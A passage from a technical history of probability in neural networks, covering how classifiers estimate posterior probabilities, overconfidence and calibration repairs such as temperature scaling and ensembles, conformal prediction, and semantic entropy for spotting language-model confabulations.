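$$-\frac{0.7}{q} + \frac{0.3}{1-q} = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad q = 0.7$$

Squared error, the penalty behind the Brier score, has its lowest point in the same place:

| Output for "7" | Average cross-entropy | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 | 0.611 | 0.21 |
| 0.9 | 0.765 | 0.25 |
| 0.99 | 1.389 | 0.29 |
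| 1 | infinite | 0.30 |

Suppose 70 of 100 images show a 7. A network that assigns "7" a probability of 0.99 for every image and one that assigns it 0.7 both answer "7" each time, so both are right 70 times. The penalty separates them because it is much larger for the overconfident network on the other 30 images.

Training reaches 0.7 in small steps. Bridle showed that with softmax and cross-entropy, the slope of the penalty with respect to a raw score is the output minus the target, where the target is 1 for the correct label and 0 for the others. If the output for "7" is 0.5, each of the 70 sevens pushes the raw score for "7" up by 0.5 and each of the 30 ones pushes it down by 0.5, for a net upward push of 20. At 0.7, the sevens push it up by 70 × 0.3 = 21 and the ones push it down by 30 × 0.7 = 21, so the score stops changing.

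Richard and Lippmann (1991), in *Neural Network Classifiers Estimate Bayesian a posteriori Probabilities*, proved the general result for any number of classes and for both penalties. The two-class case for squared error had been in a textbook since 1973, but Richard and Lippmann found that many researchers still misread their networks. Some took any output far from 0 or 1 as a sign that the network needed more training, although 0.7 may be the right output for an image that could be either of two digits. Others counted a decision as wrong unless the output for the correct class was above 0.5.

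### Three conditions

The proof assumes unlimited training data, a network flexible enough to produce the right probabilities, and training data that resemble the data in use. Richard and Lippmann tested the first two assumptions on artificial problems with a single input measurement and known probabilities. With 4,000 examples per class and 24 units in the middle layer, the network's outputs closely matched the true probabilities. The match was worse with 1,000 examples or with only four units.

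Even the larger networks did worst on rare inputs, because errors on them hardly affect the total penalty. On those inputs, one type of network behaved erratically, and the outputs of another quickly fell toward zero whatever the true probability was. Good estimates also depended on carefully choosing how far to adjust the weights at each step.

Real images are harder than these problems because no two are exactly alike. A network never receives 100 copies of the smudge, so it has to treat some different images as equivalent. A very flexible network can instead fit each training image separately. For a single image labeled "7", the penalty is lowest at an output of 1, not 0.7. Flexibility therefore helps only if there is enough data, and a network that is too flexible for its data can become overconfident.

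The third condition fails whenever the mix of classes changes, but this is easy to correct if nothing else has changed. Richard and Lippmann divide each output by the class's frequency in training, multiply by its current frequency, and rescale the results to sum to 1. Suppose a network trained on equal numbers of 1s and 7s gives the smudge 0.7 for "1" and 0.3 for "7". On a form where 7s are three times as common as 1s, the adjusted values are 0.7 × 0.25/0.5 = 0.35 and 0.3 × 0.75/0.5 = 0.45. After rescaling, the probability of a 1 is about 0.44, which matches the earlier result from applying Bayes' rule to the prior and the likelihoods. The correction assumes that people still write each digit the same way, so it doesn't help if they have switched to a different pen.

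### Speech and images, 2009 to 2012

*Practical Characteristics of Neural Network and Conventional Pattern Classifiers* (Lee and Lippmann, 1989) compared eight neural and conventional classifiers on two speech tasks and two artificial ones. The classifiers' error rates were statistically equivalent on almost every task.

About two decades later, neural networks replaced one component of the hidden Markov model in speech recognition, the probabilistic chain of states that Dragon and IBM had used. At each moment, the model requires the probability of the sound given each state. Engineers had usually estimated this with Gaussian mixtures, which are sums of bell curves fitted to the sounds that belong to a state. A neural network outputs the reverse, the probability of each state given the sound.

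By Bayes' rule, dividing each output by how common its state is gives the probability of the sound given that state, up to a factor that is the same for every state. If the network gives 0.6 to a state that makes up 6% of speech and 0.3 to one that makes up 1%, the results are 10 and 30, so the sound fits the rarer state better. The rest of the model then adds information about which states are likely to come next, so without the division the system would count how common a state is twice. Richard and Lippmann reported that the division greatly reduced word errors in their own experiments and in other groups'.

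In a summer project at Microsoft in 2009, Geoffrey Hinton, a neural-network researcher at the University of Toronto, and two graduate students took a few months to match a transcription system that the company had worked on for more than a decade, according to an account by the journalist Cade Metz retold in *Communications of the ACM*. In *Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition* (Hinton, Deng and colleagues, 2012), four research groups reported that networks with many layers outperformed Gaussian mixtures on a range of tests, sometimes by a large margin.

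In 2012 Hinton and two students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, entered the ImageNet contest, in which programs sort photographs into 1,000 categories. The contest's main measure was the error rate, the share of photographs for which the correct label wasn't among a program's five best guesses. Their entry, now known as AlexNet, had an error rate of 15.3%, and the runner-up had 26.2%.

*ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2017, a reprint of their 2012 paper with a new prologue) describes a network with eight layers of weights and 60 million parameters. Five of the layers were convolutional, meaning they applied the same small pattern detectors all over the image. The last layer fed a softmax with 1,000 outputs. Training maximized the average log probability of the correct label, which is equivalent to minimizing the penalty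 Bridle had recommended more than 20 years earlier.

### What caused the progress?

Although the old rule-based programs handled doubt badly, the use of probability doesn't explain these successes. In speech recognition, the neural networks and the Gaussian mixtures they beat were both probabilistic. Researchers also had softmax, cross-entropy and the proof by 1991, before these successes came.

The networks did need graded outputs. Suppose a unit for deciding whether to go to a cheese festival outputs yes if its total exceeds 5. Changing the weight on good weather from 6 to 6.01 leaves the output the same on nearly every day, so the output doesn't show whether the change helped. If the output is graded, even a tiny change in a weight slightly raises or lowers the penalty. Backpropagation, which Hinton and others popularized in 1986, calculates this effect for every weight in every layer,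 and the training program then adjusts all the weights at once.

Graded outputs don't have to be probabilities, though. LeCun and colleagues trained the check reader in the same way with unnormalized penalties. Richard and Lippmann found little difference in accuracy between squared error, cross-entropy and a third penalty, but all three train networks to estimate probabilities, so the result is weaker evidence for this point than it seems.

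An experiment by Bridle comes closer to separating the effect of the representation from that of the training. His model classified ten vowels using two measurements of their sound. It had one central point per vowel and calculated probabilities from the distance to each point. When each point was the average of its vowel's examples, the model got 68% of new examples right. When he trained the points to raise the probability of the correct labels, it got 78%. Both versions used the same formula for probabilities, but the second did better because he had trained it directly to tell vowels apart.

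Learned features made a bigger difference in images. Before AlexNet, most computer vision researchers thought people had to design vision systems by hand. According to Krizhevsky and colleagues, a leading conference had rejected a paper by LeCun and collaborators because it used neural networks and so offered no insight into how to design a vision system. AlexNet started from the color values of the pixels, after cropping and simple centering, and learned its own features. Removing any one of its convolutional layers made the results worse, although each contained no more than 1% of the parameters. Some of its rivals used specialized algorithms that researchers had refined for years.

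Learning so many features took a lot of data. Earlier collections of labeled images typically had tens of thousands, while the contest supplied 1.2 million. Even this wasn't enough for a network with 60 million parameters, so Krizhevsky and colleagues made more training images by cropping and mirroring the originals. Without these, the network overfitted badly, meaning it fit its training images much better than new ones.

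It also took fast computers. Training lasted five to six days on two graphics processors, chips designed for video games. The group also used units that output zero when their total input is negative and the total itself when it is positive. In a smaller test, a network with these units reached a set level of training error six times faster than one with an older type. Krizhevsky and colleagues say they could not have experimented with such large networks using the older units.

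No experiment divided the credit exactly, but Krizhevsky and colleagues measured the effects of some of their design choices. Using a second processor to double the number of feature detectors in each convolutional layer cut the error rate by 1.2 percentage points, a scheme for balancing neighboring units cut it by another 1.2, and a change in how the network summarized nearby signals cut it by 0.3. These gains are small compared with the 10.9-point lead over the runner-up. In the prologue, they attribute the long delay since the 1980s to a lack of labeled data and computing power. This is the winners' own account, but it fits the dates much better than an explanation based on probability.

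The causes also depended on one another. A network of this size would have overfitted a small collection of images, and older computers would have taken far too long to train it on a large collection. The evidence therefore supports a limited role for probability. Graded outputs made the training possible, and interpreting them as probabilities let engineers connect networks to hidden Markov models and set thresholds for rejecting doubtful inputs, but the large gains in accuracy came from learned features, data and computing power.

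### Fitting curves and weighing hypotheses

Pearl, who developed belief networks, has dismissed modern machine learning as "just fitting a curve to data" (quoted in Communications of the ACM). In a belief network, each number has a meaning that can be put into words, such as how often the alarm rings during an earthquake. The weights of a trained network have no documented connection to particular pieces of knowledge, so the network can't back up a conclusion with the steps that led to it.

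Le Mouël, Courtillot and colleagues make a similar objection in *On the evolution of the concept of probability* (2026). They describe a common type of neural network as a geometric device that divides the space of possible inputs into many regions and applies a simple linear formula in each. Training adjusts the regions and formulas to reduce a penalty. They argue that none of this involves stating a hypothesis and revising its plausibility as evidence comes in.

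Le Mouël and colleagues give the example of a network trained to predict the motion of a simulated oscillator, roughly a weight on a spring that an outside force keeps pushing. The network fitted the training period very well. Then the force changed in strength and frequency, while the law of motion stayed the same. The network, which took its own earlier predictions as input, drifted from the true motion in both timing and size. They conclude that it had learned the pattern of the observations rather than the mechanism behind them.

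One would expect this drift when Richard and Lippmann's third condition fails. Whether the drift also shows a lack of reasoning is less clear. If the network got no information about the new force, a physicist with the correct equation but the same information would have gone wrong too.

There is also a direct reply to the charge of curve fitting, which is that the curve can be a posterior probability. Suppose a program has to tell 1s from 7s by the length of the bar at the top left. Among 1s, the length averages 1 pixel, and among 7s it averages 3. In both cases the lengths follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 pixel, and the two digits are equally common. Applying Bayes' rule to a bar of length $x$ gives

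$$P(7 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(2x-4)}}$$

A single logistic unit with a weight of 2 and a constant of −4 computes exactly this. Each additional pixel multiplies the odds of a 7 by $e^2$, or about 7.4, so the weight is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio, the quantity Heckerman found behind MYCIN's certainty factors. Bridle gave more elaborate examples, including a network that performs the full calculation of a set of hidden Markov models. He concluded that training a network and training a probabilistic model can be "mathematically identical". More generally, Richard and Lippmann pointed out that an accurate output is implicitly the result of Bayes' rule.

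Fitting a curve and weighing hypotheses can thus produce the same probability. But a neural network supplies only the result, which makes it harder to update when part of the world changes. If Mr. Holmes replaces his burglar alarm with one that earthquakes don't set off, then in a belief network he only has to change the table for the alarm. A neural network trained on enough past records of calls, newscasts and burglaries could also have learned that news of an earthquake makes a burglary less likely. But it has no separate entry for how the alarm responds to earthquakes, so Holmes would have to collect new records and retrain it.

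Le Mouël and colleagues are also right that the penalty doesn't distinguish between kinds of doubt. The derivation of 0.7 used only the proportion of labels. Thirty images out of 100 may be labeled "1" because the writers meant a 1, because careless workers mislabeled them, or because the category has no sharp boundary, as when people disagree about whether a stool with a low back is a chair. In all three cases the best output is 0.7. A user who sees 0.7 can't tell whether to look for a better image, hire better labelers or define the category more clearly.

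### Perception in late 2026

AlexNet chose among 1,000 fixed labels. Leading models now use words to answer open questions about pictures, and usually get simple ones right. In November 2026, Google researchers published *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a test of 544 questions that most people find easy. One question is how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a photograph have no steam rising from them. Another is what color the third letter of each word in a neon sign is.

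The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. The questions come in groups of four close variants, and the top five averaged only 86% when Kelly and colleagues required consistently correct answers across variants and repeated tries. Some drop is unavoidable, since four independent answers that are each right 97% of the time are all right only about 89% of the time. The top five models passed every group when one success in several tries was enough, so they could generally answer the questions but sometimes failed to.

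Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers. Giving the models more time to reason helped much less on visual questions than on questions about text and symbols. One plausible explanation is that a model that misreads the color of a letter keeps reasoning from the wrong color, like the early speech programs that committed to a word too soon.

Models score worse on this test than they would on a random sample of easy questions, because Kelly and colleagues built it from questions that at least one of five models available in mid-2026 had gotten wrong at least once in four tries. They also favored failures that people would find shocking. According to Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon*, the leading models had made significant progress on the questions in the previous six months.

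The gap is much wider when a question about a picture requires a judgment that people make at a glance, such as whether a car would fit between two parked ones. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) collected such questions. People answered 93.1% correctly, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the best model in the comparison, answered 53.6% correctly even at its maximum reasoning effort.

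## Confident errors on unfamiliar inputs, and the repairs, 1991 to 2026

Perception errors do less harm if a program's confidence falls when it is likely to be wrong, because a person or another sensor can then take over. Softmax confidence often stays high instead. Since 2014, researchers have found image classifiers that assign nearly 100% confidence to labels for meaningless pictures, and others whose confidence stays high as photographs get blurrier. Several repairs exist, the oldest from the early 1990s, and they differ most in how well they work on unfamiliar images.

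### Meaningless pictures

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, looked for pictures that no person would recognize but that a network would classify with high confidence. Their program generated many pictures and kept the one with the highest output for each class. LeNet, a digit reader, soon gave pictures that looked like television static a 99.99% probability of being a particular digit. A version of AlexNet was harder to fool with static. The best static pictures for its 1,000 classes had a median confidence of 21.59%, although 45 classes reached 99%. Pictures with regular patterns raised the median to 88.11%.

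The patterns often contained a detail that sets the class apart. The "baseball" had red stitching on a white background, and the "remote control" had a grid of buttons. Many pictures repeated such a detail, and removing some of the copies often lowered the network's confidence slightly. Each copy apparently served as more evidence, much as many weak rules together could push one of MYCIN's conclusions toward certainty. Nguyen and colleagues inferred that the networks learn small and medium-sized features rather than the overall structure of objects. Training only rewards a network for telling the classes apart, and a detail such as red stitching may be enough to do that.

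These pictures came from a deliberate search. They prove that such inputs exist, not that a camera will often produce one.

Gupta, Adami and Dolson (2025), in *SPOOF*, repeated the experiment on AlexNet and two later designs, ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16. ResNet-50 is a deeper convolutional network, and ViT-B/16 is a Vision Transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of small patches. The researchers also retrained each network with an extra class for fooling pictures and searched again. The table gives the median confidence over the 1,000 classes.

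| Network | Patterns | Static | Patterns, after retraining | Static, after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 90.81% | 99.91% | 83.97% | 99.72% |
| ResNet-50 | 51.62% | 79.51% | 60.05% | 2.60% |
| ViT-B/16 | 79.48% | 99.49% | 75.42% | 99.95% |

For static, Gupta and colleagues searched about six times as long as the 2014 experiment had, so AlexNet's apparent resistance was mostly due to the shorter search in 2014. Retraining helped greatly in only one case, ResNet-50 on static, and even there a different search method reached 99.72%. All three networks choose among 1,000 fixed labels, and the newest design dates from 2020, so the results are weak evidence about the leading models of late 2026.

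### Far from the training data

Rectified linear units (ReLUs), which AlexNet made popular, are part of the explanation. A ReLU network divides the input space into a finite number of regions and calculates its raw scores with a different linear formula in each.

In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved that multiplying almost any input by a large enough number makes a ReLU classifier nearly certain of one class, provided that no two class scores end up changing at the same rate. As the multiplier grows, the input eventually enters and stays in an unbounded region where each score changes at a constant rate. The gap between the top score and the rest then grows without limit. Softmax depends only on these gaps, so the top output approaches 1.

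The single unit that told 1s from 7s by the length of the bar, with a weight of 2 and a constant of −4, behaves the same way. A 3-pixel bar scores 2, which gives an output of 0.88 for "7". A 10-pixel bar scores 16, which gives 0.9999999. Yet bars on 7s average 3 pixels with a standard deviation of 1, so a 10-pixel bar is seven standard deviations too long even for a 7. If the character must be a 1 or a 7, Bayes' rule gives the same answer as the unit, because a 1 is even less likely to have such a long bar. A low overall probability of the input would be the warning sign, but the unit leaves that term out, as IBM's speech formula did.

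Making the outputs less extreme only moves the problem to larger bars. Dividing every score by 2 lowers the 10-pixel bar's output from 0.9999999 to 0.9997, but an 18-pixel bar then gets 0.9999999. A rule that rejects low outputs doesn't help either, since these outputs are high.

Hein and colleagues pointed out that their theorem doesn't apply directly to images, because pixel brightness has a maximum. The theorem does show that nothing in the design of these networks lowers confidence as inputs get farther from the training data. This makes Nguyen's pictures less surprising but doesn't fully explain them.

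A designer can change the network or its training instead. Hein and colleagues trained networks to give every class the same probability on noise images and on the most confidently classified variations of them they could find. Confidence then fell on both noise and unrelated kinds of pictures, while accuracy on the original task stayed about the same. Another approach is to add a class for everything else, which LeCun and colleagues had thought would be hard to train. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) avoids this difficulty by giving the extra class a score that is certain to exceed the others far enough from the training data. The guarantee applies to extreme inputs, and a picture of an airplane shown to a cat-and-dog classifier may not be far enough away to be covered.

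### Why accuracy and calibration came apart

Neural networks were also overconfident on ordinary test images. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) compared LeNet, a 1990s design, with ResNet-110, a much deeper and more accurate network, on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 categories. LeNet had an expected calibration error of 4.85%, and ResNet-110 had 16.53%.

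The training penalty accounts for much of this, because a flexible network can fit each training image separately. For an image labeled "7", the penalty is 0.105 when the network's output for "7" is 0.9, 0.010 at 0.99 and 0.001 at 0.999, so more confidence in the correct label always lowers the penalty. Once a large network gets nearly all its training images right, it can reduce the penalty further just by enlarging its scores. This also raises its confidence on new images, including those it gets wrong.

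Guo and colleagues found that late in the training of a 110-layer ResNet, its error rate on test images fell from 29% to 27% while its cross-entropy on the same images got worse. A developer who tracked only the error rate would have kept training. Deeper and wider networks were also worse calibrated, as were networks with less weight decay (a penalty on large weights), though they did not claim to have proved that these choices were the cause.

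Their preferred repair, temperature scaling, divides every raw score by a single number $T$ before the softmax:

$$q_i = \frac{e^{a_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{a_j/T}}$$

With $T = 2$, for example, a top output of 0.87 can fall to 0.67. The top class stays the same, so accuracy doesn't change. The developer finds $T$ by minimizing cross-entropy on labeled images that the network did not train on, which takes a fraction of a second. The network can't have memorized these images, so excess confidence raises the cross-entropy on the ones it gets wrong by more than it lowers it on the ones it gets right.

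Temperature scaling cut ResNet-110's calibration error from 16.53% to 1.26%. On ImageNet, it cut the calibration error of a 152-layer ResNet from 5.48% to 1.86%. A more flexible repair with more than 10,000 parameters overfitted the held-out images and raised ResNet-110's calibration error to 25.49%.

A single number, $T$, can correct only a network's overall tendency to be overconfident or underconfident. Suppose a network gives 90% confidence to two equally large groups of photographs and is right on 95% of one and 85% of the other. It is well calibrated overall, so $T$ stays at 1, and the network remains underconfident on the first group and overconfident on the second. Guo and colleagues also assumed that the held-out images come from the same source as the images the network will be used on.

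Another repair, label smoothing, weakens the incentive during training by replacing the target of 1 with a lower one. The correct digit might get a target of 0.955 and each of the other nine 0.005. The penalty is then lowest at 0.955 and rises with further confidence. In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) trained 420 models on eight tasks, including mammograms from different scanners and wildlife photographs from different places. Among networks trained from scratch whose outputs were not adjusted afterward, label smoothing combined with a reward for less concentrated outputs gave the lowest calibration error on shifted images in seven of the eight tasks. With temperature scaling or a similar adjustment, no training penalty was consistently better than plain cross-entropy.

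### Averaging over many networks

All of these methods keep a single set of weights, although many others would fit the training images about as well. In the early 1990s, researchers had already worked out how to take the others into account. MacKay (1991), in *Bayesian Model Comparison and Backprop Nets*, described how to put error bars on a network's weights and outputs. The result is a Bayesian neural network, which is different from the belief networks that also go by the name "Bayesian". It treats the weights $w$ as uncertain, uses the training data $D$ to compute a posterior for them, and averages the outputs over that posterior:

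$$P(y \mid x, D) = \int P(y \mid x, w)\, P(w \mid D)\, dw$$

Suppose the unit that measures the bar also receives the difference between the stroke's thickness and the usual thickness. If everyone in the training data used the same pen, this difference is always 0, and the data can't determine its weight. Suppose weights of −1, 0 and 1 are equally plausible. For a 3-pixel bar drawn with the usual pen, networks with any of these weights output 0.88 for "7". If the bar is drawn with a marker whose strokes are 5 pixels thicker, the scores become −3, 2 and 7, and the outputs become 0.05, 0.88 and 0.999, which average 0.64. A single network with a weight of 0 would still output 0.88. Averaging lowers the confidence on the unfamiliar input without changing it on the familiar one, which no choice of $T$ can do. *The Evidence Framework Applied to Classification Networks* (1992), also by MacKay, calls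 this effect "moderation" and reports that it improved performance.

The average is hard to compute when there are millions of weights. MacKay approximated the posterior by a bell curve around the best weights, but the posterior can have many separate peaks, and a bell curve covers only one. Neal, in *Bayesian Training of Backpropagation Networks by the Hybrid Monte Carlo Method*, instead drew samples of weights by simulating a physical system moving through the space of possible weights. With enough computation, the average over these samples comes as close as desired to the true average. Neal's thesis, *Bayesian Learning for Neural Networks*, reports good results from large networks on small data sets.

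An ensemble is a cruder version of the same idea. The developer trains several networks from different random starting weights and averages their outputs. In the pen example, thickness has no effect on any training image, so training never changes the weight on thickness, and each network keeps its random starting value. The networks' outputs are therefore similar for the usual pen but differ for the marker. The computation grows in proportion to the number of networks, but the developer doesn't have to approximate a posterior.

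### What happens when the images change

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) compared these repairs under distribution shift. They trained networks on clean ImageNet photographs, then tested them on photographs with 16 types of distortion, such as blur, at five strengths each. They also tested dropout, which runs the same network many times with random units switched off and averages the outputs.

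| Method | Median calibration error | Error exceeded by a quarter of the distortions |
|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Dropout | 0.043 | 0.109 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.032 | 0.053 |

Temperature scaling did well on clean and slightly distorted images, but its error grew with the distortion, because a $T$ fitted to clean images doesn't change when the network starts making more errors. Size alone did not explain the ensemble's advantage. On another collection, networks with twice as many feature detectors were no better calibrated than normal ones under medium or strong shifts. Most of the ensemble's gain came from its first five members.

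The results were less clear outside images. When Ovadia and colleagues scrambled some of the data used to predict clicks on advertisements, the ensemble had a median calibration error of 0.100, slightly worse than the single network's 0.097, although its Brier score was better. Temperature scaling was worse than the single network on both measures. A Bayesian neural network with an approximate posterior was the most robust method on shifted handwritten digits, but it was hard to get working on datasets as large as ImageNet. A version that treated only the last layer as uncertain had a median calibration error of 0.106 on ImageNet, no better than the unmodified network.

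For a while, newer designs seemed to be solving the problem by themselves. In *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021), Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues evaluated 180 models from 16 families. Vision Transformers and another design without convolutions were among the most accurate and the best calibrated, and their calibration worsened more slowly as distortions increased. Minderer and colleagues also warned about the measure itself, because in one family the number of bins the analyst used determined whether more accurate models had higher or lower calibration error.

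Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, found that three newer designs broke the pattern by being underconfident on clean ImageNet photographs. One of them, ConvNeXt, got 86.2% right with a calibration error of 0.094, while an older Vision Transformer got 81.8% right with a calibration error of 0.038. Temperature scaling reduced the calibration errors to 0.016 for ConvNeXt and 0.021 for the Vision Transformer.

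The newer networks' calibration error fell as distortions got stronger, which can happen without a network getting better at recognizing its errors. For example, a network might get 86% of clean photographs right with an average confidence of 77%. If blur reduces its accuracy to 70% but its confidence only to 68%, the gap shrinks from 9 points to 2. Its confidence has fallen too little, but it started too low, so the two errors nearly cancel. If a developer had first raised the clean confidence to 86%, the blurred confidence might be 78%, 8 points too high. Hekler and colleagues observed this kind of reversal in a design called EVA, where temperature scaling increased the calibration error by 0.034 at the strongest level of distortion.

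The advantage also disappeared outside everyday photographs. Hekler and colleagues adapted four of the designs, old and new, to medical images. When they distorted pictures of skin lesions, every design's calibration error rose with its error rate. They concluded that the robustness on ImageNet came from training on huge numbers of similar photographs rather than from the design.

That seems to contradict Minderer and colleagues, who found that using 300 times as many pretraining images left calibration error almost unchanged in one model family, and credited the design instead. But they compared large amounts of pretraining with even larger ones. Roschewitz and colleagues compared models with and without pretraining, and found that the pretrained models were consistently better calibrated under shift, an effect they could not attribute to size. Both findings can be true if most of the benefit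 comes from smaller amounts of pretraining than Minderer and colleagues tested. No experiment has varied the design, the data and the training method separately at full scale.

Ensembles have kept their advantage more consistently than any particular design. In the 2025 comparison by Roschewitz and colleagues, ensembles of three networks were better calibrated under realistic shifts than their individual members, whatever other repair was used. The best results came from ensembles of models with large-scale pretraining, with temperature scaling applied to each member before averaging. For a single network, the most effective step was to add unrelated texture images to the set used for fitting $T$, about one for every ten familiar images. Repairs that helped under shift often worsened calibration on familiar images, so a developer has to decide which matters more.

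Two papers from the second half of 2026 are consistent with these findings. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested models for satellite images and similar data, and listed results for both repairs for five of them. At the strongest shift, ensembles lowered calibration error for all five, while temperature scaling raised it for four. *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (2026) introduces a training method that had lower calibration error than most competing methods at every level of distortion on two collections of small photographs.

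A more accurate network is sometimes a better choice than a better-calibrated one. Minderer and colleagues calculated the cost of using two networks that refer doubtful images to a person, one with fewer errors and the other with slightly better calibration. The more accurate network cost less unless the networks referred more than about 70% of the images.

### Can an ensemble separate two kinds of doubt?

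Many researchers use ensembles to separate data uncertainty from model uncertainty (also called aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty). They usually measure doubt by entropy, which for two classes is

$$H(q) = -q \log_2 q - (1-q)\log_2(1-q)$$

This is 1 bit for a 50-50 forecast and 0 for a certain one. The members' average entropy is the data uncertainty, and their disagreement makes up the rest of the total. Here are three ensembles of ten networks reading the smudge:

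| Outputs for "7" | Average output | Total | Data uncertainty | Model uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten at 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Five at 0, five at 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Five at 0.1, five at 0.9 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.47 | 0.53 |

The average output is the same in each case, but the remedies differ. If all ten networks output 0.5, more training images probably won't help, and someone should get a better scan or ask the writer. If half the networks are certain the character is a "1" and half are certain it is a "7", labeling more characters like this one should resolve the disagreement.

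Critics object that the boundary between the two kinds of uncertainty moves. A smudge that nobody can read from a scan may be easy to read from a tablet that records the movement of the pen, so doubt that seemed permanent can turn out to come from a missing measurement. Hüllermeier and Waegeman's *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2021) makes this point and answers that the division depends on context. Once a designer has fixed the inputs and the type of model, it is clear which doubts more examples could remove. This is a reasonable reply for a post office that has only scans.

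It doesn't answer a second objection, that the numbers don't measure what their names suggest. Bickford Smith, Kossen and colleagues argued in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) that researchers use the two terms for several different quantities, and that the entropy formulas can estimate them poorly. For example, the digit networks that Pavlovic and colleagues trained disagreed most about ambiguous characters.

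Agreement between networks can also mislead. Nguyen and colleagues found meaningless pictures that two separately trained networks both classified with at least 99.99% confidence. An ensemble of those two would show almost no uncertainty of either kind.

Bickford Smith and colleagues still defend a modest use of disagreement, which is to help choose which new examples to collect. That limited claim seems right, because high disagreement is a good reason to look at an image or label more images like it, but low disagreement doesn't prove that an input is familiar. The ensemble's better calibration under shift comes from the averaged output, so it doesn't depend on the division.

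### Conformal prediction

The computer scientist Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed conformal prediction from the late 1990s. It turns a network's outputs into a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability, even if the outputs are badly calibrated.

Suppose a post office wants sets of digits that contain the right one 90% of the time, and it has 99 labeled characters that the network did not train on. For each character, a program computes a score of 1 minus the network's output for the correct digit, so a higher score means a worse prediction. It sorts the scores and takes the 90th smallest, because (99 + 1) × 0.9 = 90. If that score is 0.8, the program then reports, for each new character, every digit with an output of at least 0.2. For a clear 3 with an output of 0.97, it reports only "3". For the smudge, with outputs of 0.7 for "1" and 0.3 for "7",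 it reports "1 or 7". Kimura and Shridhar's rules could give the same answer in 1991, but without a target for how often such answers would be right.

The guarantee holds because, if the new character comes from the same source as the 99 others, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. The set contains the right digit whenever that score ranks in the first 90, which happens 90% of the time. This doesn't require an output of 0.7 to mean a 70% chance of being right, though a poor network produces larger sets.

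The 90% rate is an average over many possible groups of 99 characters. The true rate for any particular group varies around 90% with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points, and it varies less with larger groups.

The guarantee is also an average over all characters. Suppose 90% of the characters are neat and 10% are sloppy. Sets that contain the right digit for 99% of the neat characters and only 9% of the sloppy ones still meet the 90% target, since 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.09 = 0.9. People with bad handwriting would get almost no benefit from the guarantee. A post office that knows which mail is sloppy can set a separate threshold for it, but needs enough labeled examples of each kind.

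The counting argument fails under distribution shift. If people switch to thick markers, the new scores may be mostly high, and the right digit may be missing from far more than 10% of the sets. The method also can't help when no label is right. A lowercase "l" in place of a digit will probably yield a set containing only "1", with nothing to show that the character isn't a digit.

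## Language models: probabilities of words, not of claims, 2020 to 2026

Conformal prediction can report a set of digits because a program can check all ten. Nobody can list every possible answer to an open question, so a language model builds its answer a piece at a time. At each step, a softmax gives a probability to every token in the model's vocabulary (a token is a word or part of a word). A program picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the steps:

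$$P(w_1, \ldots, w_n) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(w_i \mid w_1, \ldots, w_{i-1})$$

IBM's speech group used the same product of probabilities but estimated each word's probability from only the two words before it. Current models can use thousands of preceding words.

A language model assigns probabilities to wordings, and several wordings can express the same claim. Suppose a user asks for a minor painter's birthplace, and the model outputs "Paris" with probability 0.40, "It is Paris" with 0.35, "Lyon" with 0.15 and "It is Lyon" with 0.10. The model names Paris with probability 0.75, although no single wording has a probability above 0.40. The gap between the probability of a claim and that of any one wording widens as answers get longer. A ten-word sentence whose words each have a probability of 0.8 has a probability of about 0.11, even if every alternative would have meant the same thing.

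The 0.75 is the probability that the model will output the claim, which can differ from the probability that the claim is true. If three-quarters of the texts that mention the painter's birthplace say Paris because of an error in one encyclopedia, a model that fits those texts well will answer Paris about 75% of the time, even though the painter was born in Lyon.

### Grouping answers by meaning

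A program can't add up every wording of a claim, but it can sample some answers and group them. Farquhar and colleagues presented this method, semantic entropy, in Nature in 2024, building on work by Kuhn and colleagues. *HalluScan* (2026) lays out the steps. The program asks the same question several times. A second model then judges whether one answer implies another, and two answers go in the same group if each implies the other. The program computes the entropy of the groups:

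$$H = -\sum_{k} p_k \log_2 p_k$$

Here $p_k$ is the share of the answers in group $k$. Some versions, such as the one in *OpenHalDet* (2026), add up the probabilities of the answers in each group instead of counting the answers.

In the painter example, the four wordings have an entropy of 1.80 bits and the two claims have 0.81, so more than half of the apparent uncertainty was about phrasing. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) describes a model that is asked for the capital of Canada and answers "Toronto", "Montreal", "It's Vancouver" and "The answer is Toronto". These answers make three different claims, with an entropy of 1.5 bits. All four answers are wrong, and the disagreement among them is a warning that the model may be unreliable on this question.

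If the model had answered "Toronto" every time, the entropy would have been zero and the error would have gone undetected. An ensemble also misses errors that its members share. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes semantic entropy as a method for detecting confabulations, which are only those false answers that are arbitrary and so tend to change from one sample to the next.

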